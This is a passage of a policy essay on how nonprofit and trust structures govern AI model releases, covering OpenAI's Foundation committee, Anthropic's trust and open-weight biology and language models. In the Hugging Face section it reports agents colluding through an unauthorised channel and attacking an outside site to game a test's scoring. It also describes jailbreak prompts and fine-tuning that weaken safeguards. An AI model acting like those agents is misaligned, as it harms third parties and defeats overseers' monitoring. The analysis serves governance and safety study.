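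Nonprofit status helps when the pressure to release comes from investors, but not when it comes from a donor who has paid for a public model and expects to see one. The charity may need that donor's next grant, so the donor can have much of an investor's influence without owning anything. Hwang and Lund add that donors may not watch managers closely enough to stop them from serving themselves.

Scientists also build careers on publication, so a researcher who has spent two years on a model wants the paper, the citations and other laboratories using the result. These rewards are much the same in a charity, a university or a company. A charity founded to make science open faces additional pressure to release the model. Staff may have joined because it promised openness, and directors who withhold the weights will have to explain why they are not breaking that promise.

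A nonprofit cannot sell shares to pay for computing, so it must find grants, borrow, earn revenue or accept computers from a partner with its own interests. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a subsidiary for investors in 2019 because training advanced models was so expensive (Murray and Andhov, 2026, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*). Funding is less of a problem for smaller models, which can still be dangerous in biology.

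Restraint also costs money. The charity must pay specialists to test the model, and if it withholds the weights, it must protect them from theft for as long as they remain dangerous. Hosted access would let it offer the safe uses, but it would need computers to run the model and staff to watch for abuse. Uploading the files to a public website costs almost nothing, so a poor charity may be able to easily afford only the least cautious option.

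### Evidence from hospitals, care homes and foundation-owned firms

Nobody has compared large numbers of nonprofit and for-profit AI developers, but researchers have done so for hospitals and care homes. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, McHugh, Lasater and colleagues (2026) compared 798 nonprofit and 143 for-profit hospitals in ten American states, using records of more than 1.17 million admissions. After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals, they found that the risk of death within 30 days was higher in for-profit hospitals, by 1.13 percentage points for medical patients and 0.48 points for surgical patients.

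McHugh and colleagues attributed 40% to 45% of these differences to nurse staffing. In for-profit hospitals, 71% of nurses said staffing was unsafe, against 54% in nonprofits. The for-profit hospitals did not lack money, since their operating margins averaged 6.9%, while the nonprofits' averaged -1.8%. These findings are close to what Hansmann would predict, because patients can hardly judge staffing before admission.

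Other results are less consistent. Leung, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction*, examined 4.6 million American heart attack admissions. The odds of an unplanned return within 30 days were 15% higher at for-profit hospitals than at nonprofit and government hospitals combined, but a slightly smaller share of for-profit patients died during the first stay (6.26% against 6.53%, before adjustment). In China, *The relationship between hospital ownership, in-hospital mortality, and medical expenses* found mostly no difference in deaths or costs between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals.

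An Australian study suggests that having no shareholders is not enough to lower care home residents' risk of death. Rahja, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality*, started with records of 205,079 residents and matched similar people across different kinds of home. Over the first year, the risk of death was higher in for-profit than in nonprofit homes by 13% in cities and 17% in the regions just outside them, with no difference found in remote areas. Government homes also have no shareholders, but in the regions just outside cities their residents had a 20% higher risk of death than nonprofit residents. Residents of government homes went to hospital less often, so the ranking of ownership types also depends on which outcome is measured.

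These harms all fall on customers. The customers most like strangers are those who cannot complain. *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* describes earlier research in which for-profit homes tended to give worse care to residents who had dementia or no living relatives. This fits the idea that the profit motive is most dangerous to people who cannot protect themselves.

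Pollution is an even closer comparison, because it harms people who have no dealings with the firm. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in the published version of *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability*, matched listed foundation-owned companies with others of similar size in the same industry for 2003 to 2020. The foundation-owned firms had better environmental and social scores and committed to larger emission cuts after the Paris climate agreement. Thomsen, in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, puts their lead on the combined score at 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Copenhagen Business School's *Research* reports that firms under charitable foundations tended to do better than those under family foundations, which suggests that a foundation's purpose matters as well as its ownership of the firm.

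One reason for caution is that the result depends partly on the method. In the early draft, foundation-owned firms came out ahead of family firms but only "no worse" than investor-owned ones. The result also concerns commitments to cut emissions rather than actual cuts. In a companion paper, *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2025), the same researchers found that foundation-owned firms performed at least as well financially as their peers, but acknowledged that cause is hard to establish because ownership rarely changes. Foundations that own companies, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, helped fund that work.

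The hospital and care home studies also have difficulty establishing cause, because ownership is not assigned at random. They give moderate support to the idea that nonprofits spend more on quality that outsiders cannot see, a tendency that would help with testing and security. But a charity that gives away its model weights earns no fees from them, may have no inspector and cannot undo the release, whereas hospitals charge patients, are inspected and can correct poor staffing later. The studies are also about the temptation to save money, so they provide little evidence about scientists who want to share their work.

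### A small charity with a dangerous model

Suppose an American charity with fifteen employees and five directors has trained a model to help design vaccines. The charity's purpose is "to advance open biomedical science", and an agreement with its main donor requires it to publish the weights in June. In May an employee discovers that the model is also good at proposing mutations that would help a virus evade existing vaccines.

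The chief executive can postpone the release, and the board can confirm or reverse that decision by three votes to two. The donor has no vote. The employee can object but cannot overrule the board. However, anyone with access to the files could publish them against the board's orders.

Withholding the weights would probably not breach the directors' duties. They could reason that open science is meant to benefit the public and that this release would not. Courts generally defer to directors who inform themselves and act in good faith. The same deference would protect a board that read the test results, judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, and published the weights. The directors' duties are much better at preventing carelessness and self-dealing than honest mistakes about risk.

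Few people outside the charity would know there was a decision to make. Even the board may hear of the discovery only if the chief executive reports it. Lott and colleagues found that, where charities must notify the attorney general of major transactions, the most common triggers are mergers, voluntary closures and sales of assets. Giving away a model is none of these, so the attorney general would probably learn of the danger only if an employee or director complained.

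If the complaint came before June, the attorney general could ask a court to stop the release. In many states a director who had lost the vote could also sue, but members of the public normally could not. The donor could sue under its agreement, but the agreement requires publication, so the lawsuit would push the charity to release the model. Private lawsuits are also an uncertain way to enforce a charity's purpose. When Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its founding mission, the jury decided in May 2026 that he had sued too late and never ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned that mission.

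After publication, the attorney general could seek to remove the directors, and victims of an attack could sue for damages. The victims would have to show that the model contributed to the attack, and a charity of this size might not have the money to pay them.

The charity could have prepared for this when it was founded. Its stated purpose could have put public safety ahead of openness, and its grant agreement could have allowed it to withhold a dangerous model without losing the money. It could also have required staff to send test results directly to the board and to an outside reviewer with the power to delay publication. An attorney general could enforce a rule like that far more easily than a general duty to benefit the public.

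## Nonprofit control of a commercial developer: OpenAI and Anthropic

A nonprofit that needs more money than donors will give can control a company that raises the money from investors. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has worked this way since 2019. Its rival Anthropic has never been a nonprofit, but it gave a trust the right to choose most of its directors. Both arrangements are meant to let people without an investor's motives influence what the company does with a dangerous model.

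### OpenAI's path from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary for investors and capped their returns. The cap for the earliest investors was 100 times the money they put in. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept full control.

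On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had the legal power to do this without anyone's consent. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many of them stood to profit from a planned sale of employees' shares. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

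The episode is good evidence that a nonprofit board depends on staff and funding it does not control, but weaker evidence about whether a board could hold back a dangerous model. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. Employees would also find it much easier to accept one postponed launch than the loss of their chief executive.

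In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to make the subsidiary an independent public benefit corporation and leave the nonprofit to charitable work in health, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, were already reviewing its plans. OpenAI dropped the full separation after "engagement and prompting" from both, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On 28 October 2025 it completed a different restructuring, in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group.

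The table draws on the comparison of the three arrangements in *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the original plan.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the company | Full control of management | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the directors and can halt releases on safety grounds |
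| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |

The Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation will receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain objects that this could bias release decisions, because it rewards growth when the public needs caution. The directors cannot keep the Foundation's gains for themselves, but a charity with ambitious plans for its money may still want the share price to rise.

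### How the Foundation can stop a release

Suppose OpenAI wants to launch a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The decision passes through several hands:

1. Staff test the model. A group of senior employees called the Safety Advisory Group then recommends what safeguards it needs.
2. OpenAI's executives accept or reject the recommendation.
3. The Safety and Security Committee, which consists of Foundation directors, oversees the executives' decision. It can require more safeguards or halt the release.
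4. If the company defied the committee, the Foundation could replace the company's directors.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company policy that defines its High and Critical levels, sets the roles of the advisory group and the executives. The committee's power comes from the agreements with the attorneys general. The committee can halt a release even where the framework's risk thresholds would allow it, which matters when a model stays below a threshold only because the tests missed something.

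Under a related duty, the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. If postponing the launch would cost the company $3 billion, the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that loss against the danger, but OpenAI Group's directors must ignore the loss to shareholders. However, a director who thinks OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals could argue that the mission itself requires the revenue.

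The limits of "safety and security" are also unclear. Not For Private Gain reports that the term covers everything the committee's members do and decide, but that a September 2024 document describing the committee's powers in more detail is not public. A decision about lobbying or pricing could affect safety without falling under the rule.

The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, but shareholders can remove up to a third of them in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders would need about nine tenths of their combined votes to succeed. On the October 2025 ownership figures, they could not reach that without Microsoft. The Foundation would also choose the replacements, so shareholders who removed a cautious director could not install a compliant one.

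The attorneys general can go to court if the Foundation's directors neglect these duties. Foundation directors must be available to meet them twice a year, and company executives at least every quarter. OpenAI must notify them 21 days before it changes the company's mission or weakens the Foundation's rights. None of the commitments that Delaware lists requires OpenAI to notify the attorneys general before it releases a dangerous model.

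### What the committee has done with its power

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Altman was one of its first members (OpenAI, 2024) but left that September. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but only observes meetings of OpenAI Group's board.

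The best public evidence of how the committee works is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony, calls it encouraging but points out that the public does not know when or why the committee acted.

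So the committee can slow a launch, and the company has gone along with it. But a week's delay tests the company's willingness to comply much less than a half-year delay in which it loses its lead over a competitor. We don't know which models were involved or how long the delays lasted, so we cannot tell which kind Kolter meant.

Critics also doubt that the Foundation is independent of the company. Nine of its eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI says this keeps the mission and commercial success together and avoids fragmented governance. The arrangement has some merit, because a director who attends the company's meetings hears about a new model much earlier than an outsider would. The legal duties of both roles also put the mission first on safety. But the nine shared directors have to judge, for the Foundation, decisions they made for the company.

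*OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' assessment published a year after the agreements, also alleges personal conflicts of interest. It cites, for example, a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras and says that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held Cerebras shares. Not For Private Gain adds that two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. These ties concern purchases and sales rather than model releases, but they make it harder to regard the directors as disinterested.

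The agreements gave the Foundation a year to find a second director who, like Kolter, would not sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. The Foundation said he would also join the Safety and Security Committee and observe the company's board without a vote. He remains an adviser at CAISI but takes no part in its model evaluations or any of its work concerning OpenAI.

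*OpenAI Report Card* suggests that Christiano's appointment may have been a public relations move. Whatever the motive, he has the technical knowledge to question a test result, which is more useful on this committee than experience running a bank. It is too early to know how much difference he will make.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The agreements do oblige the company to give the Foundation support and access to its employees, so the committee may have plenty of help. But the terms are not public, and this help would come from people whose own work, or whose colleagues' work, the committee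 is reviewing.

### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running as agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim was to learn how an automated test scored answers so that they could fool it.

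OpenAI had several chances to intervene. Not For Private Gain, drawing largely on OpenAI's own disclosures, reports that staff noticed agents exchanging messages in May but did not understand the significance. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later.

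The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried out the attack, and said so publicly the next day.

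OpenAI's first statement said its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the company's later timeline, the internal alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face went public. OpenAI has since acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says the agents' behaviour was unintended and the models were running without the safeguards used in its public products.

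The committee's best-known power, over releases, was of no use here because the harm came from internal testing. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, so it could presumably have demanded better monitoring or a halt to the tests, but only if someone had told it about the warning signs. OpenAI has not said publicly whether anyone did before the attack. If nobody did, the main failure was in reporting to the committee; otherwise, the committee bears more responsibility.

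The committee had a clearer role after the attack. OpenAI (2026) stated that the committee was overseeing the company's review and receiving regular briefings on new controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's most advanced training, a longer pause in certain large training runs, and delays to the development and release of GPT-6 Astra. The company resumed its largest paused run on 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September with stronger safeguards and limited the model's most advanced security functions to a small group of testers.

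These delays must have been expensive, so they are evidence that OpenAI will give up time for safety, but not that the nonprofit made it do so. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, mentions the committee. The committee may have ordered the delays, approved them or merely heard about them.

The committee also had to judge Astra's safeguards without a settled rule about what was enough. OpenAI had promised to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, because the existing version did not set out the safeguards such a model would need. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI designated Astra as Critical without having made the update. The company had announced in August that it would revise the framework.

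### The attorneys general and Musk's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has done more than the small charity offices described earlier usually can. When OpenAI's restructuring went through, his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions to ensure that the company would put safety first and use its charitable assets as intended. On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack.

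The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring and misled the public about the danger. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state wants civil penalties. It also wants changes to how the company works, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

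The state could have brought much the same lawsuit against a developer with no nonprofit origins. The front page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which apply to companies whether or not a charity controls them. OpenAI's nonprofit structure did give the office an existing relationship with the company and a right to regular meetings, although neither prevented the attack.

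The agreements also require OpenAI Group to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had not published a report by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain listed what it hoped to see in one: when the committee had used its powers, how it learned of incidents, and what staff and money it had. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell a committee that examined every model and found nothing wrong from one that never examined them closely.

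Campaigners also complain that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. Fortune (2026) reports that the nonprofit's tax filing for 2024 left out the word "safely", which had appeared in an earlier version of its mission statement. The omission probably has little practical effect, because Delaware still describes the mission as including the safe development of AGI, and the company directors' duty on safety comes from the agreements, not from the tax form.

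Musk's lawsuit could have settled the more basic question of whether OpenAI held his donations in a charitable trust, which would have legally required it to use them for the purpose they were given. He had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years, and he argued that the money came with an obligation to run OpenAI as a charity for the public's benefit. He claimed that OpenAI broke the trust when it built a business that enriched investors.

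Because the court dismissed his claims as filed too late, it never decided whether a charitable trust existed or whether OpenAI had breached it. The dismissal therefore doesn't prove that the restructuring was lawful or unlawful.

The result also shows why private lawsuits are a poor way to police a gradual change. The time limit for suing generally starts when the claimant knew, or should have known, about the wrong. OpenAI became more commercial in public steps over several years. A donor who sues after the first step may have little harm to show, but the time limit may expire before the harm is obvious. For the public, the most useful part of the trial was Kolter's and Taylor's testimony.

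### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders organised it as a public benefit corporation, so it never had charitable assets to protect or a charity to restructure. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust whose trustees elect some of the company's directors and choose their own successors. Under the latest terms, which Fortune described in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk…* (October 2026), the trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own the company's shares. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026.

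The seven co-founders control almost everything else that shareholders vote on. Their holding company owns a single special share that carries 50.1% of those votes. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their ordinary shares, which would not reduce this control. It ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. People who bought shares in November therefore have almost no say, even if they all vote together.

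| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Foundation appoints all of them | The trust elects a majority |
| Influence over a particular release | A Foundation committee can halt it | The trust acts through the directors it elects |
| Financial interest of the overseer | The Foundation owns a large stake | Trustees may not directly own shares |
| What other shareholders can do | Remove up to a third of the directors a year, by a two-thirds vote | Very little against the founders' 50.1% |

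Anthropic's trustees hold no shares, so they lose no money if a release is delayed. This is an advantage over OpenAI's arrangement, but the trustees' power is less direct. If they learned that Anthropic planned to release a dangerous model in four days, they could try to persuade the board or replace the directors they elect, and the new directors could then overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's committee can order a halt itself. Anthropic's directors must also weigh shareholders' interests when they decide about safety, whereas OpenAI's must ignore them.

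The trust's power has no end date, but Fortune notes that its terms can be amended. Under the version Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If a rule like that still applies and the founders' share counts towards the vote, weakening the trust would require votes from both the founders and other shareholders, such as public investors.

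This structure protects Anthropic from investors who want a model on the market quickly. It offers much less protection against a mistake by the founders, who may sincerely believe that a release is safe or that holding it back would give the lead to a worse company. The directors whom the trust elects are then the main check inside the company, and they need enough information and confidence to disagree with the founders.

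### What a power to halt needs

The power to halt a release is of little use to a committee that does not know something is wrong. If a release can go ahead unless the committee objects, gaps in its knowledge favour release. Requiring written approval reverses this, because the company must first persuade the committee that it has seen enough. Not For Private Gain understands OpenAI's committee to have an approval right, but the company has not published the wording. The difference matters most when a developer plans to publish weights, because the committee cannot get them back if it objects after release.

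The Hugging Face attack is a good reason to require approval before risky internal tests as well as before launches. Staff who discover serious incidents would also need to tell members directly, within a day or so, without waiting for executives to decide what is important. A part-time committee cannot read thousands of test records, so it needs a few specialists whom it hires, pays and can protect from dismissal by the company.

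A committee with the power to hold back a model also has to survive using that power. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had the legal authority to do so but had not prepared the staff or investors for their decision. Holding back a model would be easier if OpenAI had already published the conditions for doing so and told investors and large customers that launch dates depend on them. Employees would then see a halt as the application of a known rule. The company could also pay bonuses that do not depend on launch dates.

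Finally, someone outside the company must be able to find out when the committee did not act. OpenAI could give the attorneys general a confidential record of every model the committee reviewed, including what the committee knew and decided, and publish a shorter version once the security risk had passed. If a model later caused harm, a court could then see whether the committee had approved it despite a warning or had never received one.

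## Nonprofit and public developers that publish their weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to deal with any danger before release, whereas OpenAI's committee can still act after a hosted model has launched. Several nonprofits and public institutions have published weights, and all of them had openness among their aims from the start.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

The Arc Institute is a nonprofit research organisation in Palo Alto, California. In February 2025 it released Evo 2, a model that predicts which of DNA's four chemical letters comes next in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word in a text. Arc trained it on 9.3 trillion letters from more than 128,000 genomes. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), the model could distinguish harmful from harmless mutations in BRCA1, a gene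 associated with breast cancer, with over 90% accuracy. It could also write new sequences as long as a simple bacterium's genome.

Arc built Evo 2 with the chip maker Nvidia and published the weights, code and training data. A model that can write genomes might help someone design a dangerous virus, so the developers used data exclusion, which means leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Marrogi and McCarty explain in *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* that the developers removed viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

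Excluding a subject from the training data is meant to keep working after a user has removed a model's refusals, because the model cannot reveal what it never learned. Arc said it had ensured that Evo 2 would not give productive answers about the excluded pathogens. BioNews, summarizing the scientific paper, reports that the model produced only random DNA when the researchers prompted it for viruses that infect humans. This is good evidence that the exclusion worked on the model as published, but *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* found that further training can restore part of what the developers left out.

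The exclusion also makes Evo 2 of little use to a laboratory that wants to predict how a human virus will mutate so that it can update a vaccine. Arc withheld that ability from everyone because it could not publish it for vaccine designers alone.

### The bacterial viruses

Arc left bacteriophages in the training data. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and doctors sometimes use them to treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Researchers have since used Evo models to design new bacteriophages and made them in the laboratory, where some infected and killed their host bacteria. *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025), published by BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI risk, reports 16 new viruses, several more infectious than the natural ones they were based on. It concludes that biological AI tools are "raising the ceiling on what's possible".

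A model wrote complete, working viral genomes. The resulting viruses are no threat to people, but commentators worry that a later model might do the same for viruses that infect humans.

There are reasons to doubt that this will happen soon. The US National Academies' report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found that biological models had limited ability to predict pathogenesis (how an organism causes disease), though the models are improving. A more lasting obstacle is that making long DNA molecules and putting them into living cells is slow and expensive, which limits how quickly anyone can test a design.

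Specialised tools also require expertise, but this barrier may be falling. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, predicts that people will soon ask AI agents biological questions, and that the agents will run the tools and explain the results in plain language.

The bacteriophage work means that developers of more capable genome models will depend more heavily on excluding data from training, because a failure of that safeguard would expose a more useful ability. The work doesn't show that Evo 2 is dangerous.

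### Filtered language models kept their gaps for longer

The most encouraging evidence about excluding material from training data comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without certain biology. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and AISI collaborated on the work. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (mostly weights), which is small by current standards.

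The full filter had two steps:

1. A program searched every document for terms that are common in papers on dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking.
2. A small AI classifier examined the remaining documents and rejected those it judged to be about the unwanted topics.

The strictest version of the filter skipped the second step and discarded everything the first had flagged, about 8% of documents in the main training phase and 9% in the final one. It also removed a lot of harmless biology text. Even the two-step filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

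The researchers then tested the models on facts related to biological threats but fairly harmless in themselves. In the harder version of the test, where a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

Next, the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

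The filtered models also kept their knowledge gaps when the researchers trained them further on unrelated text, while the same training quickly undid the main rival safeguard. This matters for published models because users often fine-tune them for legitimate purposes and could remove a safeguard by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run more. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training material, and point out that the comparatively harmless dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to create. But they did not measure how much material an attacker would need.

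The team's models were also much weaker than the ones people worry about. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the questions on a standard test of hazardous biology. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor measure of whether a model could help with a long laboratory project.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts that appear in its prompt. The filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. An AI agent with a search tool could find such passages itself, and *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that agents may weaken safeguards based on filtering. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model adds less.

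Filtering training data probably works better against some dangers than others. In studies, removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. If they are right, filtering is more promising for biology than for cybersecurity, where much of the dangerous skill is ordinary programming.

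### Why Evo 2 may be different

The results may conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things. The Evo 2 study tested whether further training improved the published model, whereas O'Brien and colleagues compared filtered models with an otherwise similar unfiltered one. A filtered model can improve with further training and still be far behind an unfiltered one.

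The kind of knowledge removed may also matter. One fact about a virus often doesn't help a language model predict another. Genomes of very different species share patterns, and Evo 2 is designed to find them. What it learned from the organisms left in its data may therefore partly carry over to those left out. The strict language filter removed harmless material close to the dangerous subject, which would have reduced any such carryover.

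Evo 2 is also much stronger for its field. Its larger version has 40 billion parameters, and Arc described it as the largest AI model in biology at its release. A capable model may learn a subject missing from its training data faster than a deliberately undertrained model would.

These explanations are tentative because the studies differ in so many ways. A charity preparing to publish a genome model should give more weight to the Evo 2 result, which comes from the same kind of model.

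### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Excluding dangerous material from training also keeps that knowledge from trusted researchers. A developer could train two models, one with the material and one without, but that roughly doubles the cost. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Dario Amodei mentioned research on separable parts, a collaboration with the company AE Studio, that may offer an alternative. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to get both versions from one training run.

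They add small extra modules to an ordinary network, one for each sensitive subject. Training then works as follows:

1. When the model trains on ordinary text, the main network learns from it.
2. When it trains on virology, the virology module always learns, and the main network learns only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module.
3. After training, the developer can delete the virology module and leave the rest of the model in place.

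Roland and colleagues tested deletable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data from the start, and performance on everything else stayed close to normal. One training run produced all five versions of the model, while filtering needed five runs. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module hurt performance on its subject more in larger models.

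The method also handled imperfect labels better than filtering did. Real training data contain dangerous documents that nobody has identified, and an ordinary filter lets them through. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, filtered models did as well on the subjects the filter was meant to remove as a normal model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for models with modules. The researchers think that once a module has specialised in virology, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts.

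Much of a small model's performance on any subject comes from general knowledge of language, so a figure of 60% is less of a failure than it may sound. A bigger concern is that the researchers tried to restore deleted subjects with only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the ability. They measured how well models predicted specialised text, so the results don't show whether deleting the cybersecurity module would stop a model from breaking into a network.

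If the method works on larger models, a charity could publish a version without the virology module and let vetted laboratories use the complete one. The charity would then have to protect the complete version from theft and decide whether to publish the virology data. Some useful and dangerous abilities may overlap too much for any method to separate them.

### Switzerland's Apertus

Apertus is a family of language models from two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre. Version 1.5, released in October 2026, comes in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) presents it as public infrastructure that reduces dependence on a few providers. The project published the weights and code under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, and trained only on openly available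 data, which it lists in full.

To download the models from Hugging Face, a user must accept an acceptable-use policy. The site records the user's agreement, and the project can send updates to people who have deployed the model, including warnings about faults. Developers of freely downloadable models usually cannot do this. But Apache 2.0 allows anyone who has the weights to pass them on, and the next person may never see the policy. Even if the policy is legally binding, it will not stop someone who accepts it dishonestly.

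The checks before release were more substantial. Because users could remove the models' refusals, Xu and colleagues made versions without them and tested those for help with weapons and other serious crimes. They also gave these versions to outside evaluators. A single risk that was both likely and severe could block the release. The project keeps the detailed test criteria private because they could help someone with bad intentions, but it offers its review on request.

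Testing versions without refusals is the right approach for published weights. The refusals in Apertus are fairly weak anyway. The 8-billion-parameter model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5% when testers used prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards. Xu and colleagues say the main protection against malicious use is the models' limited capability.

The two models answered 53.5% and 56.7% of questions correctly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, compared with 49.8% for the smaller Olmo 3 model from Ai2. Guessing would give about 25%. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the test's biology questions, so these results are weak evidence of what the models know. The project's manual tests are probably better evidence, though outsiders have to ask for the review.

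Apertus's main safeguard is its limited capability, which is reasonable while the model is well behind the leading ones. But the project exists partly to close the gap between fully open models and the rest, and each improvement will weaken that safeguard. For a later version, the developers may need to exclude some data from training or be truly willing to cancel the release.

### Ai2 and EleutherAI

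Ai2 and EleutherAI are nonprofits that publish models for other researchers to study. Ai2 releases Olmo's weights, code and complete training data for any use. For the *Deep Ignorance* models, EleutherAI and its partners published the weights and code but withheld the collection of documents that their filter removed.

They said they did this "in an abundance of caution". The precaution follows from their argument that good training material is an attacker's main difficulty, since a ready-made collection would save an attacker some of the work. They justified publishing the models themselves partly on the basis of marginal risk, because the models were weaker than similar ones people could already download.

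Ai2's approach gives researchers more to work with, while EleutherAI's exception gives them somewhat less in exchange for a little more safety. Neither example shows what the organisation would do with a model it thought was dangerous. A developer can easily defend publishing a model because it is weak, but would need another reason to publish a much stronger one.

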